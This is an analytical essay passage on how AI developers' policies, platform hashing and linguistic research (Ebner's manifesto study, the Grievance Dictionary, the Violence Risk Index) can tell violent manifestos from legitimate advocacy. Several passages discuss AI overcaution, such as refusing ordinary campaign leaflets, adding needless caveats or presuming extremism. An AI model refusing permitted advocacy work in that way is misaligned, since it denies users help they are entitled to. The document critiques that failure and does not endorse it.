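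The campaigning rule therefore restricts almost nothing in most manifestos. It also doesn't help identify dangerous ones. An essay praising arson against a ministry would easily comply with the rule, while a polite leaflet about library opening hours could violate it if a party ordered five hundred versions. A model that declines to write those leaflets is enforcing a rule about elections and should not treat the user as a possible extremist.

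### What the developers tell their models

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the *Model Spec* as a formal framework for model behaviour. The version of 27 October 2025 opens with red lines that rule out any use of OpenAI's models to facilitate severe harms, including acts of violence, terrorism and persecution. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists more specific rules that bear on manifestos. The model must not facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views, contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence, or produce hateful content directed at protected groups. It should, however, comply with requests to transform text that the user supplies.

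The *Model Spec*'s rule on political persuasion depends on targeting, whereas the usage policy depends on scale. A model may write persuasive political material for a broad audience, but it shouldn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group to change their views. Even a single letter, which isn't "scaled", would therefore conflict with the *Model Spec* if it were designed to play on the fears of recently widowed voters in one district.

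OpenAI tells its models not to produce material that could aid recruitment, incite ideological violence or glorify violent extremist groups. It also acknowledges that people generally distinguish a liberation movement's call to arms from a terrorist group's, and asks the model to treat the subject with nuance. OpenAI doesn't provide a test for telling the two apart, and governments have disagreed about particular movements for decades, so the model has to decide.

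The permission to transform text covers translating an attack manifesto for a court, but it also covers making the manifesto shorter and more stirring, which would produce better propaganda than the original. The rule against contributing to extremist agendas should override the permission in the second case, but the model has to recognize such requests.

Anthropic relies more openly on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026) sets only a few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints. Anthropic's summary gives the example of significant help with a bioweapons attack. None of the constraints is specifically about extremist writing. For everything else, Claude is to weigh how likely, severe and widespread a harm would be, and how much difference its help would make, against values such as education, creative work and political freedom.

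Claude's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. A thousand people asking for a furious manifesto against landlords would mostly be tenants, students and people angry about a deposit. A request for the Christchurch manifesto with a local mosque as the target would come from a very different group. The exercise doesn't set a threshold for refusing, though. The constitution says that some tasks are too risky even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, but it leaves Claude to judge whether a piece of propaganda is one of them.

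The guidance on persuasion is clearer. Claude must be strictly honest in what it sincerely asserts, but arguing a side at a user's request isn't a sincere assertion. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be able to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognise. They warn against failures such as adding needless caveats, moralising when no one asked, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. A model following this guidance would write the nurses' declaration without inserting the health authority's side.

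Yuval Shany, a law professor, writes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear rules, but he credits it with concrete tools such as worked examples and ranked priorities. Relying on principles seems to involve a trade-off. Literal rules produce silly results for a sit-in, as the usage policies show, and judgment can avoid them. But a user can't predict how Claude will judge her draft, and if Claude declines it, she has no specific rule to contest. That fits poorly with article 19's requirement of a clear rule.

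Models also may not follow the published rules closely. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, reviewed the policies of eight developers and gave each one's model 64 lawful but controversial prompts. They called the policies vague and found that every model except DeepSeek's was more likely to write an abstract argument on a topic than content for social media. They suggest that models may be more sensitive to requests that look like advocacy, a distinction most of the usage policies don't make. This pattern is relevant to manifestos because they are a form of advocacy, though it may have faded, since newer models have replaced all eight.

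### Attack manifestos on social platforms

Social platforms usually deal with an attack manifesto after the attack, when they already know the text is connected to violence. Meta told California's attorney general in a 2024 report that it handles extremism on Facebook and Instagram under its standard on Dangerous Organizations and Individuals. Under this standard, Meta designates certain groups and people as dangerous and removes content that glorifies or supports them. It also designates individual attacks and then removes material the attacker produced about them, but users may still report on the attack or condemn it.

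This rule depends on where a text came from. It covers an attacker's mild paragraph on farm subsidies as well as his call for murder, while a far more violent essay by someone who never hurt anybody comes under other rules. This is a sensible way to deny attackers the audience they wanted, and the platform doesn't have to judge how the text would affect readers. The rule doesn't help with a text whose author hasn't attacked anyone yet.

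Platforms share information about terrorist material because taking down one copy achieves little if others keep appearing elsewhere. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. It runs a database of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of terrorist material its members have identified. The early entries were mainly images and videos, and in 2021 GIFCT decided to add attackers' manifestos.

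A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. A member company that finds an attack manifesto can add its hash to the database without having to share the document. Other members compare the hashes in the database with hashes of what their users upload. A match means the upload is probably the same item, and the platform decides under its own rules whether to remove it, send it to a reviewer or leave it up as part of a news report.

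The simplest kind of hash matches only identical files. Other methods measure similarity, so they can recognise a copy with a new title page. One common method cuts each text into overlapping runs of a few words, then divides the number of runs the two texts share by the number of distinct runs across both. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no runs in common score 0. The platform treats two texts as the same if they score above a threshold it chooses.

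The Buffalo attacker's text, with its 23% overlap with the Christchurch one, shows the limits of this method. If the two texts were equally long and 23% of the runs in each matched, the score would be 0.23 ÷ (1 + 1 − 0.23), or about 0.13. A threshold of 0.8, which would be reasonable for finding re-uploads, would miss it. A threshold of 0.1 would find it but might also flag a scholarly article that quotes a manifesto at length. A text that took only the ideas would score close to zero.

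A request to an AI model is harder still to check against a database, because there is no text to compare until the model writes one. That text will usually be new, since language models keep producing different responses, as Google notes of Gemini. The lack of a match shows only that a finished draft differs from the manifestos of past attackers, which is true of both the nurses' declaration and a first manifesto by someone planning a murder.

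In a conversation, matching is useful only when a user pastes in a document and asks the model to work on it. A match can identify a known attack manifesto even if the title and author have been removed, but it doesn't show why the user has it. A doctoral student who wants the argument summarised and an admirer who wants it adapted to his own town would get the same match.

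## Judging the text by its content

Most of the texts that users ask for are new, so a model usually has to judge the content itself. Ebner and colleagues, anthropologists at Oxford, tried to establish what to look for by comparing fifteen manifestos. They asked which themes appear in the writings of people who turned to violence but not in those of people who didn't.

Nine of the texts are by writers classed as violent. Seven are manifestos from attacks in Norway (2011), Isla Vista in California (2014), Charleston (2015), and Christchurch, Poway, El Paso and Halle (all 2019). The other two are *Mein Kampf*, by Hitler, and *Milestones*, by Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian Islamist sentenced to death for plotting to assassinate President Nasser.

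Three texts are by writers whom the researchers class as extreme but non-violent: the *Communist Manifesto*, *The Lawful and Prohibited in Islam* by the scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and *Defeating Eurabia* by Fjordman, a Norwegian far-right blogger. The three moderate texts are Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*, Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" and Greta Thunberg's speech "Our House is on Fire".

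### Identity fusion and threat

The study starts from identity fusion, a theory about why people risk their lives for groups. Fusion is a bond in which a person's identity and the group's feel like one. A fused person keeps a strong sense of self and takes an attack on the group personally. In identification, by contrast, people take on a group's beliefs and customs and become less aware of themselves as individuals. Ebner and Whitehouse, in *Mapping threats from terrorists and tyrants*, describe two routes to fusion. One is a belief in shared ancestry. The other is a shared life-changing experience, often a painful one such as combat, which helps explain why soldiers talk of bands of brothers.

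Fusion is usually harmless. In most societies people are most strongly fused with their own families, and this doesn't make them hate other families. Fused Americans who saw the victims of the Boston Marathon bombing as family sent help. According to Whitehouse's fusion-plus-threat model, fusion leads to violence only when the person also believes the group is in danger. Violence becomes even more likely if the group's norms condone it, or if the person sees the other side as a single hostile mass.

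Whitehouse and others have tested the theory with questionnaires on groups including Libyan revolutionaries, Brazilian football fans and Cameroonian farmers. Fusion was mostly associated with willingness to fight for the group, though Ebner and Whitehouse acknowledge an Indonesian study in which identification predicted extreme violence better than fusion did.

Someone planning an attack can't be expected to answer a questionnaire honestly, so Ebner and colleagues looked for signs of fusion in writing. They looked mainly for family words applied to people who are not relatives, such as "brothers", "sisters" and "our blood".

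### What the researchers counted

Ebner, the lead author, worked through more than 4,000 pages and recorded which of thirteen themes appeared in each text. To check that other people understood the themes as she did, she collected 265 sentences that illustrated them, drew 100 at random and removed the authors' names. Two extremism researchers, and later 24 non-specialists, assigned each sentence to a theme. The two researchers agreed with her more than 80% of the time on most themes. The non-specialists, who used a slightly revised list, agreed more than 90% of the time on almost every theme.

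The table shows how many texts contained each theme, according to the coding in the study's appendix.

| Theme | Violent (9 texts) | Extreme, non-violent (3) | Moderate (3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification with a group | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Family language for the in-group | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Slurs | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Demonization (the other group as evil) | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Dehumanization | 6 | 0 | 0 |
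| Existential threat | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Conspiracy by the other group | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Inevitable war | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Justification of violence | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Martyrdom | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Violent role models | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| No hope in peaceful methods | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls to violence | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Slurs, calls to violence and family language for the in-group separate the violent texts from the others almost perfectly. Existential threat is a much weaker marker, because two of the extreme texts and one moderate one also contain it. The figures for inevitable war are inconsistent. Ebner and colleagues write that the theme occurs in six of the nine violent texts and in none of the others, but their appendix also lists it in *Defeating Eurabia*.

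Speeches by King and Thunberg show why a model can't judge a text by a list of words alone. King calls white people his brothers and imagines the sons of slaves and of slave owners sitting at a "table of brotherhood". Ebner and colleagues did not count this as fusion with an in-group, because King's family includes all of humanity. They counted Thunberg's warning about everyone's future as an existential threat, but noted that it also concerns all humankind. When a model meets this kind of language, it should therefore check whom the text excludes from the group. King's speech excludes nobody, so it doesn't give his listeners an enemy to fight.

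### How far the result holds

Fifteen texts is a very small sample. If four in ten non-violent manifestos used family language for their own side, a random sample of six would still contain no examples of it about one time in twenty (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05). The most useful comparison is with the extreme but non-violent texts, but there are only three of those, so the chance of finding no examples rises to more than one in five (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). The sample also wasn't random, since the researchers chose the texts themselves.

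The agreement figures show only that the coders could label sentences Ebner had already picked out as examples. The coders didn't read the manifestos, so they couldn't have noticed a theme she had missed. Ebner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Ebner also knew which authors had been violent, and that could easily influence a close decision.

Some decisions were close. She counted Qutb's description of Muslim believers as brothers as fusion, but not al-Qaradawi's phrase "brotherhood of Islâm". The study's list of words that suggest calls to violence includes "forcible overthrow", a phrase Marx and Engels use. The table still records no call to violence for the *Communist Manifesto*, because readers disagree about whether the revolution would be peaceful. Each decision is defensible, but changing either one would have put a nonzero value in a row that is now all zeros.

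The model's main claim is that the themes are dangerous in combination, so the combination should be tested separately. In the appendix, the *Communist Manifesto* and *Defeating Eurabia* each have an existential threat, a demonized opponent and a theme that condones violence, but neither has family language. Only a judgement about a few words therefore separates these two texts from the violent group.

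The model also misses one killer, the Isla Vista attacker, who murdered six people. He wrote about his own suffering rather than that of men in general, so Ebner found neither fusion nor a threat to a group in his text. It contains four of the thirteen themes, while Fjordman's contains six. In an interview with the trade publication Research Live, the Oxford team suggested that "incel" attackers, who blame women for rejecting them, may be an exception because they tend to be loners. The Isla Vista text did contain explicit announcements of violence, which a reader would be unlikely to overlook.

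The result may not extend to other ideologies, because six of the seven attack manifestos Ebner and colleagues studied come from the far right. Jihadist attackers seldom leave manifestos, and the Islamic State usually claimed attacks afterwards through its own news agency. The researchers also found no comparable texts from far-left attackers.

It is also unclear how much family language reveals about the person using it. The Oxford researchers think that authors reveal their fusion without meaning to. Demir and Çona (2024), who studied five attackers' texts in *Taking stock of far-right terrorism through manifestos*, warn that a manifesto may be deliberately curated. If so, an attacker might write "brothers" without feeling any such bond, either to win over readers or because he copied the word from an earlier text. They also cite a finding that attackers post their manifestos on average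 1 hour and 43 minutes before the attack. The studies therefore deal with finished documents, not requests to write them.

Family words are conventional in many peaceful movements too. Suppose the nurses at the rural hospital open their declaration like this:

> Sisters and brothers of the night shift, they lied to us for three years, and now they mean to let this town die. Our petitions failed. We have nothing left to lose. We fill the square on the first of May.

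The nurses are calling for a demonstration, and nothing in the passage suggests that anyone should get hurt. But someone who applied the categories mechanically could find the complete dangerous combination here. The nurses use family language, describe a threat to their town's survival, present their opponents as wicked and have given up on petitions, and Ebner and colleagues count despair of peaceful methods among the norms that condone violence.

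### A closer comparison

It's easy to tell King from a man who attacks a mosque, but harder to tell attackers from people who share their ideology and don't openly call for violence. Allchorn, Dafnos and Gentile compared these two groups in *The Role of Violent Conspiratorial Narratives*, a 2022 report for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), the research arm of the GIFCT.

They compared six attackers' texts from 2015 to 2020 with texts by far-right groups. Five of the attackers' texts are also in the Oxford study, and the sixth comes from the 2020 attack in Hanau, Germany. The groups are Der Dritte Weg in Germany, the Traditionalist Worker Party in the United States, and two in Australia, Nationalist Alternative and the Australia First Party, which signed a joint declaration.

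For each of nine texts, Allchorn and colleagues identified the distant enemy supposedly behind everything, the nearby enemy, the traitors and the virtuous in-group. All nine fit this scheme and contain the story that white people are dying out and being replaced. The researchers conclude that the similarities between violent and non-violent texts outweigh the differences. They also counted words with the Grievance Dictionary, a tool for scoring threatening language, and found proportionately more violent language in Der Dritte Weg's programme than in some attackers' texts. They caution that the groups' texts were short, which may have distorted this result.

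The main differences they report are that the groups' texts have no explicit violent language, no "sense of awakening" and no immediate urgency. None of these is as informative as it looks:

- Allchorn and colleagues called the groups' texts non-violent because they don't explicitly call for violence, so the lack of explicit violent language follows largely from the selection. The Oxford team avoided this problem by sorting texts according to what their authors did.
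- An awakening is the moment when an author says he finally saw the truth. A party programme has little reason to include one, whatever the party intends.
- Urgency varies among the attackers. Allchorn and colleagues found none in the Halle text and no direct urgency in the El Paso text.

The two studies disagree about dehumanization. Ebner found it in none of her six non-violent texts, whereas Allchorn and colleagues report it in all three of theirs. One likely reason is that white nationalist groups are more prone to it than the authors Ebner chose. The two teams may also mean different things by the word. Ebner looked for comparisons with animals and other language that treats people as less than human. The passages that Allchorn and colleagues quote from the three groups are hostile and mention extinction, but none compares people to animals or disease.

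The two results are otherwise compatible. The themes can distinguish an attacker from King but not from a party that shares the attacker's view of the world. A model that finds a replacement conspiracy in a draft may have good reason to decline it as hateful, but shouldn't infer that the user is planning an attack. Allchorn and colleagues say their findings don't predict violence.

### Violent and non-violent users of one forum

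Differences in genre matter less when everyone is writing in the same place. *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (Scrivens, 2023) compared 3,000 posts on the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront by right-wing extremists who had been violent offline, others who had not, and users of one sub-forum in general. The counts below are from Scrivens's 2022 summary for GNET, which has the same title.

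| Content of posts | Violent users | Non-violent users | General sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremist ideology | 748 | 1,328 | 857 |
| Personal grievances | 48 | 87 | 108 |
| All signs of mobilising for violence | 157 | 277 | 189 |
| Pushing others to action | 46 | 150 | 91 |
| Encouraging violence | 10 | 28 | 14 |
| Terrorist symbols, figures and slogans | 61 | 21 | 26 |
| Accepting violence as necessary | 3 | 0 | 0 |
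| Praising past attacks | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Violent ideological outbursts | 3 | 4 | 16 |

The non-violent users posted more of almost everything that might alarm a reader, and encouraged violence nearly three times as often as the violent users did. The main exception is symbols and slogans, which made up 39% of the violent users' mobilisation count but only 8% of the non-violent users'. Several of the other counts are too small to support any conclusion.

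Scrivens suggests that violent users kept a low profile because they feared that the police or anti-racist groups were watching. The non-violent users may have seen themselves as ideologues who supply ideas for others to act on. If so, their posts could still contribute to violence.

Scrivens and Chermak (2025), in *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, review the wider project, which follows 99 users. Violent users generally posted less than non-violent users, but there were exceptions. Calls to violent mobilisation made up a noticeably larger share of violent users' posts on the forum's busiest days than on other days. Some violent users posted more of these calls just before they left the forum. The data don't include the dates of each user's violence, so nobody can tell which posts came before it and might have served as a warning.

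A conversation with an AI model is also more private than a forum. A violent person might be less guarded with the model, or might assume somebody is reading and be just as careful. Still, the counts support judging a text separately from its author.

### Ebner's 2026 book

More material and better comparisons would improve on an analysis of fifteen manifestos. *The Language of Terrorists* (Ebner, 2026) compares attackers' texts with non-violent political writing, using both statistics and close reading. According to an interview in Magdalen College's *Terrorists and Trolls with Dr Julia Ebner*, the research also covers chat logs, and its comparison groups are extremists who never used violence and average political users. The average users matter most for a model, because most people who ask for help with a manifesto presumably resemble them more than they resemble extremists.

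The book also simplifies the scheme. Instead of thirteen themes, Ebner now emphasises four ingredients of what she calls a "deadly cocktail": identity fusion, an existential threat, a demonized out-group and an atmosphere that glorifies violence. She also proposes a Violence Risk Index.

The four ingredients are easier to remember than the thirteen themes, but some of them are weak evidence on their own. In the 2022 study, demonization appeared in all nine violent texts, all three extreme ones and *The Second Sex*. Ebner would reply that the ingredients are dangerous only in combination. It is therefore important that a reader doesn't find fusion too readily, as a mechanical reader would with the nurses.

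Ebner's claims have also become bolder. In 2022 she and her colleagues wrote that their framework could not reliably identify every would-be terrorist, and that the findings needed confirming, ideally by independent researchers, before anyone designed interventions around them. In the Magdalen interview she says that when all four ingredients appear, there is a "high likelihood" that the person is a violent extremist. That may be true of the people she studied, but according to IDSB's *The Language of Terrorists*, a notice for one of her lectures, extremist beliefs and threats are widespread online and only a small minority of people go on to violence. Even a good marker could therefore pick out mostly people who never attack anyone.

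Most of the follow-up work so far comes from the same group. Ebner and colleagues have applied the framework to far-right online groups. Ebner and Whitehouse are extending it to heads of state, and report statistically significant patterns in a pilot study of 700,000 words from twenty leaders. The team told Research Live that some of the security agencies and technology firms it had advised were already taking steps to use the framework.

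### Which features should count

The ranking below lists features that call for caution when a model is asked to write or improve a text. It puts first those that could do the most harm if the text reached readers and that legitimate advocacy seldom needs. The ranking draws on the counts above, but it is a judgement that no study has tested. It applies to the text and is not meant for estimating whether the user is violent.

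1. Calls to violence. The author urges readers to hurt people or announces that he will do so himself. Ebner found this in eight of the nine violent texts and in none of the others, and it is also what incitement laws are mainly about. The model has to allow for slogans and metaphors, such as the Iranian "death to Khamenei". A specific target, date or method leaves much less room for an innocent reading. Even this feature isn't always clear. Ebner found no call to violence in the Charleston text, whereas Allchorn and colleagues think its author was asking others either to commit more violence or simply to do something.

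2. Justification of violence. The author argues that hurting certain people is right or necessary. This can be dangerous without any explicit call. Allchorn and colleagues describe research on two German anti-immigration campaigns in which a story of collective self-defence made violence seem logical even where nobody proposed it. It ranks below calls to violence because it has many legitimate uses, including the Declaration of Independence and any defence of a just war. It should count heavily if the targets are living civilians, and very little if the author is defending a rebellion that ended decades ago.

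3. Dehumanization. Ebner found this in six of the violent texts and in none of the others, though the GNET report makes the zero less convincing. It should count most when the author says that a whole people are vermin by birth. An insult about what someone does is much less serious. Some words are ambiguous. The Oxford team told Research Live that "plague" could be either demonization or dehumanization depending on the context, and the category matters because demonization is so common in peaceful writing.

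4. Praise of attackers. Only four of the nine violent texts named violent role models, so its absence is hardly reassuring. When it is present it means more, because ordinary campaigners have no need to hold up a mass murderer as an example. Demir and Çona found that the attackers they studied celebrated earlier ones, and the authors of the Poway and El Paso texts both expressed admiration for the Christchurch attacker. Honouring people who fought a dictatorship is different, though readers will disagree about some cases. This feature could reasonably rank above dehumanization.

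5. "Nothing else works". Five of the violent texts rejected peaceful methods as useless. On its own this is weak evidence, because people also say it before a strike, a sit-in or a blockade like the fishermen's. The claim should count only if the author uses it to argue for violence.

Family language, claims of existential threat or conspiracy, and predictions of war rank below all of these. They can make a text that calls for or justifies violence more persuasive, and so more dangerous, but they are not reasons to refuse a text that does neither.

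Three other features should not count against a text at all:

- Anger. On Stormfront, the general sample contained 16 violent outbursts, compared with three from the violent users and four from the non-violent ones. The nurses are angry because they think patients will die.
- Urgency. Ebner and colleagues treat urgency as something that all fifteen of their texts have in common, including King's and Thunberg's, so it cannot distinguish the violent ones.
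- Radical aims. All fifteen authors called for radical change. De Beauvoir wanted to transform relations between men and women everywhere, and in 978 pages Ebner found no justification of violence.

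## Scoring the language by computer

A reader needs time and judgement to apply the features in that ranking. Several researchers have tried to automate part of the work with programs that score a text, which would be quicker and more consistent. The simplest programs count words from fixed lists. Ebner and colleagues developed the Violence Risk Index from the fifteen manifestos they studied. It counts phrases that belong to their themes and combines the counts into a single score. The newest method uses a language model to estimate the writer's identity fusion.

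### Counting words

The usual tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that measures what share of a text's words belong to categories such as anger, power or family. Kaati, Shrestha and Cohen used it in *Linguistic Analysis of Lone Offenders Manifestos* (2016) to compare attackers' manifestos with other writing, such as personal blogs. According to *The Grievance Dictionary* (van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues, 2020), they found that the attackers used more words about anger, other negative emotions and power, and fewer about friendship. These differences don't help much in telling manifestos from advocacy writing, because a declaration by nurses against closing their hospital would probably differ from a personal blog in the same ways.

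van der Vegt and colleagues thought that LIWC lacked the categories that matter most for judging threats, so they built a dictionary of their own. They asked 21 people with experience of threat assessment what they look for in a threatening text, and condensed the answers into 22 categories, including weaponry, murder, hate, grievance and loneliness. Thirteen doctoral students suggested words for each category, and the researchers added related words by computer. Finally, 2,318 online participants rated how well the words fitted their categories, on a scale from 0 to 10. The version that the researchers tested keeps the 3,643 words with an average rating of at least 7.

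A text's score for a category is the number of matching words divided by the total number of words. The nurses' opening has 41 words, including "die", which they used about their town but which the dictionary gives as an example of its suicide category. The opening's suicide score is therefore at least 1 ÷ 41, or 2.4%, which is higher than the 1.85% average for attackers' manifestos.

### How the comparison group changes the result

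Researchers usually report the difference between two groups of texts as an effect size called d. They subtract one group's average score from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much texts vary around their group's average. If attackers' texts averaged 2% hate words, other texts averaged 1%, and the standard deviation were one percentage point, d would be 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

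van der Vegt and colleagues cut 22 manifestos by lone attackers into 4,572 excerpts of about 100 words. They compared these with 680,792 neutral texts from blogs and forums, and with 461,950 posts from Stormfront, the neo-Nazi forum. Their 2020 preprint, a draft released before journal publication, gives quite different figures from the published 2021 version of *The Grievance Dictionary*. In the table, a positive number means that the attackers used more words from the category.

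| Category | 2021: d against neutral texts | 2021: d against Stormfront | 2020 preprint: d against neutral texts | 2020 preprint: d against Stormfront |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 1.16 | 0.84 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Murder | 1.27 | 0.96 | 1.32 | 0.14 |
| Weaponry | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.65 | 0.16 |
| Soldier | 1.57 | 1.27 | 1.79 | 0.74 |
| Suicide | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.21 | −0.26 |
| Deadline | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
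| Grievance | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

In the preprint, the result depends heavily on the comparison group. Murder words separate attackers from bloggers very clearly but hardly separate them from Stormfront users. The comparison group matters much less in the published figures, which supersede the preprint's. Most of the differences are smaller with Stormfront users than with bloggers but still large, and the difference for deadline words is larger.

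The two versions use the same number of excerpts and posts, so the results presumably changed because the program scored them differently. For instance, the average share of "soldier" words in the attackers' excerpts fell from 11% to 4%. The published figures are the ones to use, but it is worrying that a change in scoring can turn a negligible difference in murder words into a large one.

Even a large d leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a d of 0.84 would mean that a random excerpt from an attacker contained more hate words than a random Stormfront post about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. The 72% is only a rough guide because word counts in short texts don't follow a bell curve closely.

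A less obvious comparison in the published version is more damaging. The researchers also had texts from 789 people who had each written an abusive message to a politician and an essay about whatever was on their minds. Hate words made up 1.83% of these essays, close to the 2.04% in the manifestos. Grievance words made up 1.71% of the essays and only 0.56% of the manifestos. The same people used fewer hate words in their abusive messages (1.29%) than in their essays. Presumably people who write about their own worries often say they hate things without meaning anybody harm.

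The researchers also trained programs to classify texts using these scores. In the published version, a program that used only the Grievance Dictionary correctly identified 94% of texts as attackers' excerpts or Stormfront posts, and one using LIWC reached 99%. These figures are probably too high. The researchers divided excerpts between training and testing, and they don't describe keeping excerpts from the same manifesto together. If they didn't, a program could do well by recognising an author it had already seen. The researchers also acknowledge that the programs may be detecting differences in topic.

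One test in the preprint, which the published version leaves out, comes closer to what an AI company would need. Van der Vegt and colleagues trained a program to distinguish attackers' manifestos from neutral blog posts, then tested it on 500 Stormfront posts and 500 neutral forum posts. With the Grievance Dictionary alone, it flagged nearly every Stormfront post but also 90% of the neutral ones. With LIWC added, it flagged only 6% of the Stormfront posts. Overall accuracy was 55% and 51%, respectively, close to chance. The test was hard because Stormfront posts are not attack manifestos, but a company would face the same problem whenever a user's draft differed from the program's training texts.

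The preprint concludes that the dictionary can help people understand angry texts but isn't yet suitable for predicting what their writers will do. Nobody has tested it on equally violent texts by people who did and did not go on to attack, which is the comparison that matters most. *Finding Hay in a Haystack*, Gillbard's doctoral thesis on far-right attackers' manifestos, concludes that tools such as LIWC are not suited to analysing them. Other researchers still build on word counts. In *Psycholinguistic and Structural Features in Manifestos of Violent Offenders*, Kahr and Strembeck feed scores from LIWC, the Grievance Dictionary and a similar tool into a network that links documents with similar content.

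### The Violence Risk Index

The Violence Risk Index uses lists of words and phrases for twelve of the thirteen themes that Ebner had looked for in the manifestos. It leaves out identification with a group, which was common in peaceful texts too. Ebner and colleagues divided the twelve themes according to how well each had separated the violent manifestos from the others:

- Family language for the in-group, dehumanization, justification of violence and calls to violence had separated them best. Together they carry a weight of 0.54.
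- Slurs, demonization and the belief that peaceful methods are hopeless had done so less clearly, and carry 0.25.
- Existential threat, conspiracy, inevitable war, martyrdom and violent role models had shown no statistically significant difference. They carry 0.21, because earlier research on terrorism often mentions them.

Each weight is the average of the set's share of the twelve themes and a score for statistical significance, which the researchers fixed at 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The first set has four themes, a share of 0.33, and a significance score of 0.75, so its weight is 0.54. This is a reasonable start, but the researchers chose 0.75 and 0.25 without using data about violence. The results also fit awkwardly with the theory behind the Index, in which fusion leads to violence when people believe their group is in danger, because existential threat was further from statistical significance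 than any other theme.

The researchers tested the Index on messages from four far-right groups and two ordinary forums. The table gives the share of messages containing three of the markers, and the final score.

| Group | Messages | Family language | Calls to violence | Slurs | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum | 1,164 | 0.86% | 1.55% | 2.75% | 88 |
| Charlottesville 2.0, a chat server for organisers of the 2017 rally | 35,607 | 0.42% | 0.25% | 2.47% | 36 |
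| Anticom, a white supremacist chat server | 188,302 | 0.11% | 0.25% | 2.10% | 28 |
| The Right Server, a far-right chat server | 678,246 | 0.17% | 0.10% | 1.36% | 18 |
| FootballForums.net | 304,910 | 0.14% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 4 |
| Third Hour, a Mormon forum | 161,977 | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1 |

On Iron March, for example, the four most heavily weighted markers appeared in 0.945% of messages on average, the next three in 1.233%, and the last five in 0.276%. The weighted sum is 0.54 × 0.945 + 0.25 × 1.233 + 0.21 × 0.276 = 0.877. Multiplying this by 100 and rounding gives the published score of 88.

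So a score of 88 doesn't mean an 88% risk of anything, and the scale doesn't stop at 100. Ebner and colleagues call scores above 70 "very high", 30 to 70 "high" and 10 to 30 "medium", without explaining how they chose these cutoffs. They also label Anticom "high", although its score of 28 falls in their medium range.

The scores broadly match what the researchers knew about each group's links to violence, which is encouraging, but the test included no extremist group without such links. The researchers described Iron March as mainly violent and the other three far-right groups as partly violent, and the two ordinary forums were not extremist. An index that measured only extremism, or only racism, could therefore have produced much the same ranking. Ebner and colleagues list this as an open question and made no statistical comparison between the groups.

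Slurs contribute more than half the score of every far-right group except Iron March, even though they belong to the set with the middle weight. Family language, which is the sign of fusion in the theory, was slightly more common among the football fans than on Anticom. Iron March's high score comes from a small sample, in which 0.86% is only ten messages.

### Removing the false positives by hand

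Ebner and colleagues wanted to miss as few markers as possible, so their program also picked up variants and misspellings of the listed terms. As a result, it flagged messages about pets as dehumanization and messages about actual brothers as fusion. The researchers reviewed samples of the flagged messages by hand and removed the false positives before calculating the scores. They write that the rate of false positives was very high but don't give a figure.

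Reviewing by hand is sensible in a research project, but it means the published scores measure the program and its human reviewers together. Some of the reviewers' decisions were close. For example, one user wrote that he was fighting for what he believed was right, which could mean a physical fight or a political one. A service that scored drafts automatically would have to do without reviewers or employ a great many of them.

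The Index is also unreliable for short texts. If a program treated each of the four sentences in the nurses' opening as a message, family language would appear in one of them, or 25%. That theme has a quarter of the 0.54 weight, so it alone would give a score of 25 × 0.135 × 100, or about 338. Writing "sisters and brothers" would therefore give the nurses a score almost four times as high as the neo-Nazi forum's. Ebner and colleagues never intended this use. They studied only groups, required at least 1,000 messages from each, and left it to later research to test whether the Index works for individuals.

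### The fusion score

Wright, An and Ahn (2025), in *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, had the narrower aim of predicting from someone's writing how that person would score on the standard questionnaire for identity fusion. The questionnaire has seven statements, for example about being one with a group or being strong because of it. People rate each from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

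The program is based on the idea that fused people treat themselves and their group as almost interchangeable, and that this affects how they write even when they don't say so. It hides each group word in a text, such as "we" or "church", and uses a language model to calculate how probable words like "I" and "me" would be in the gap. It then does the reverse, hiding words like "I" and "me" and calculating how probable the group words would be. For each gap, it takes the square root of each candidate word's probability, so that very small probabilities still count, and adds the results. The score for each direction is the average of these sums over all the gaps.

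The harmonic mean, 2ab ÷ (a + b), combines the two directions, a and b, into one score that is high only if both are high. If a were 0.4 and b were 0.1, the score would be 0.16, compared with an ordinary average of 0.25. The program also measures how well family words would fit in place of the group words, which could reveal a kin-like bond in someone who never writes "brother".

Besides these measures, the program bases its final prediction on word counts (some of them from the Index), the output of another trained classifier, and a long list of numbers that represent the text's overall meaning but that people can't easily interpret. Its training material came from a collection of 871 short essays that people had written about their country, religion or university, together with about 350 texts by OpenAI's GPT-4o and some paraphrases made by translation software.

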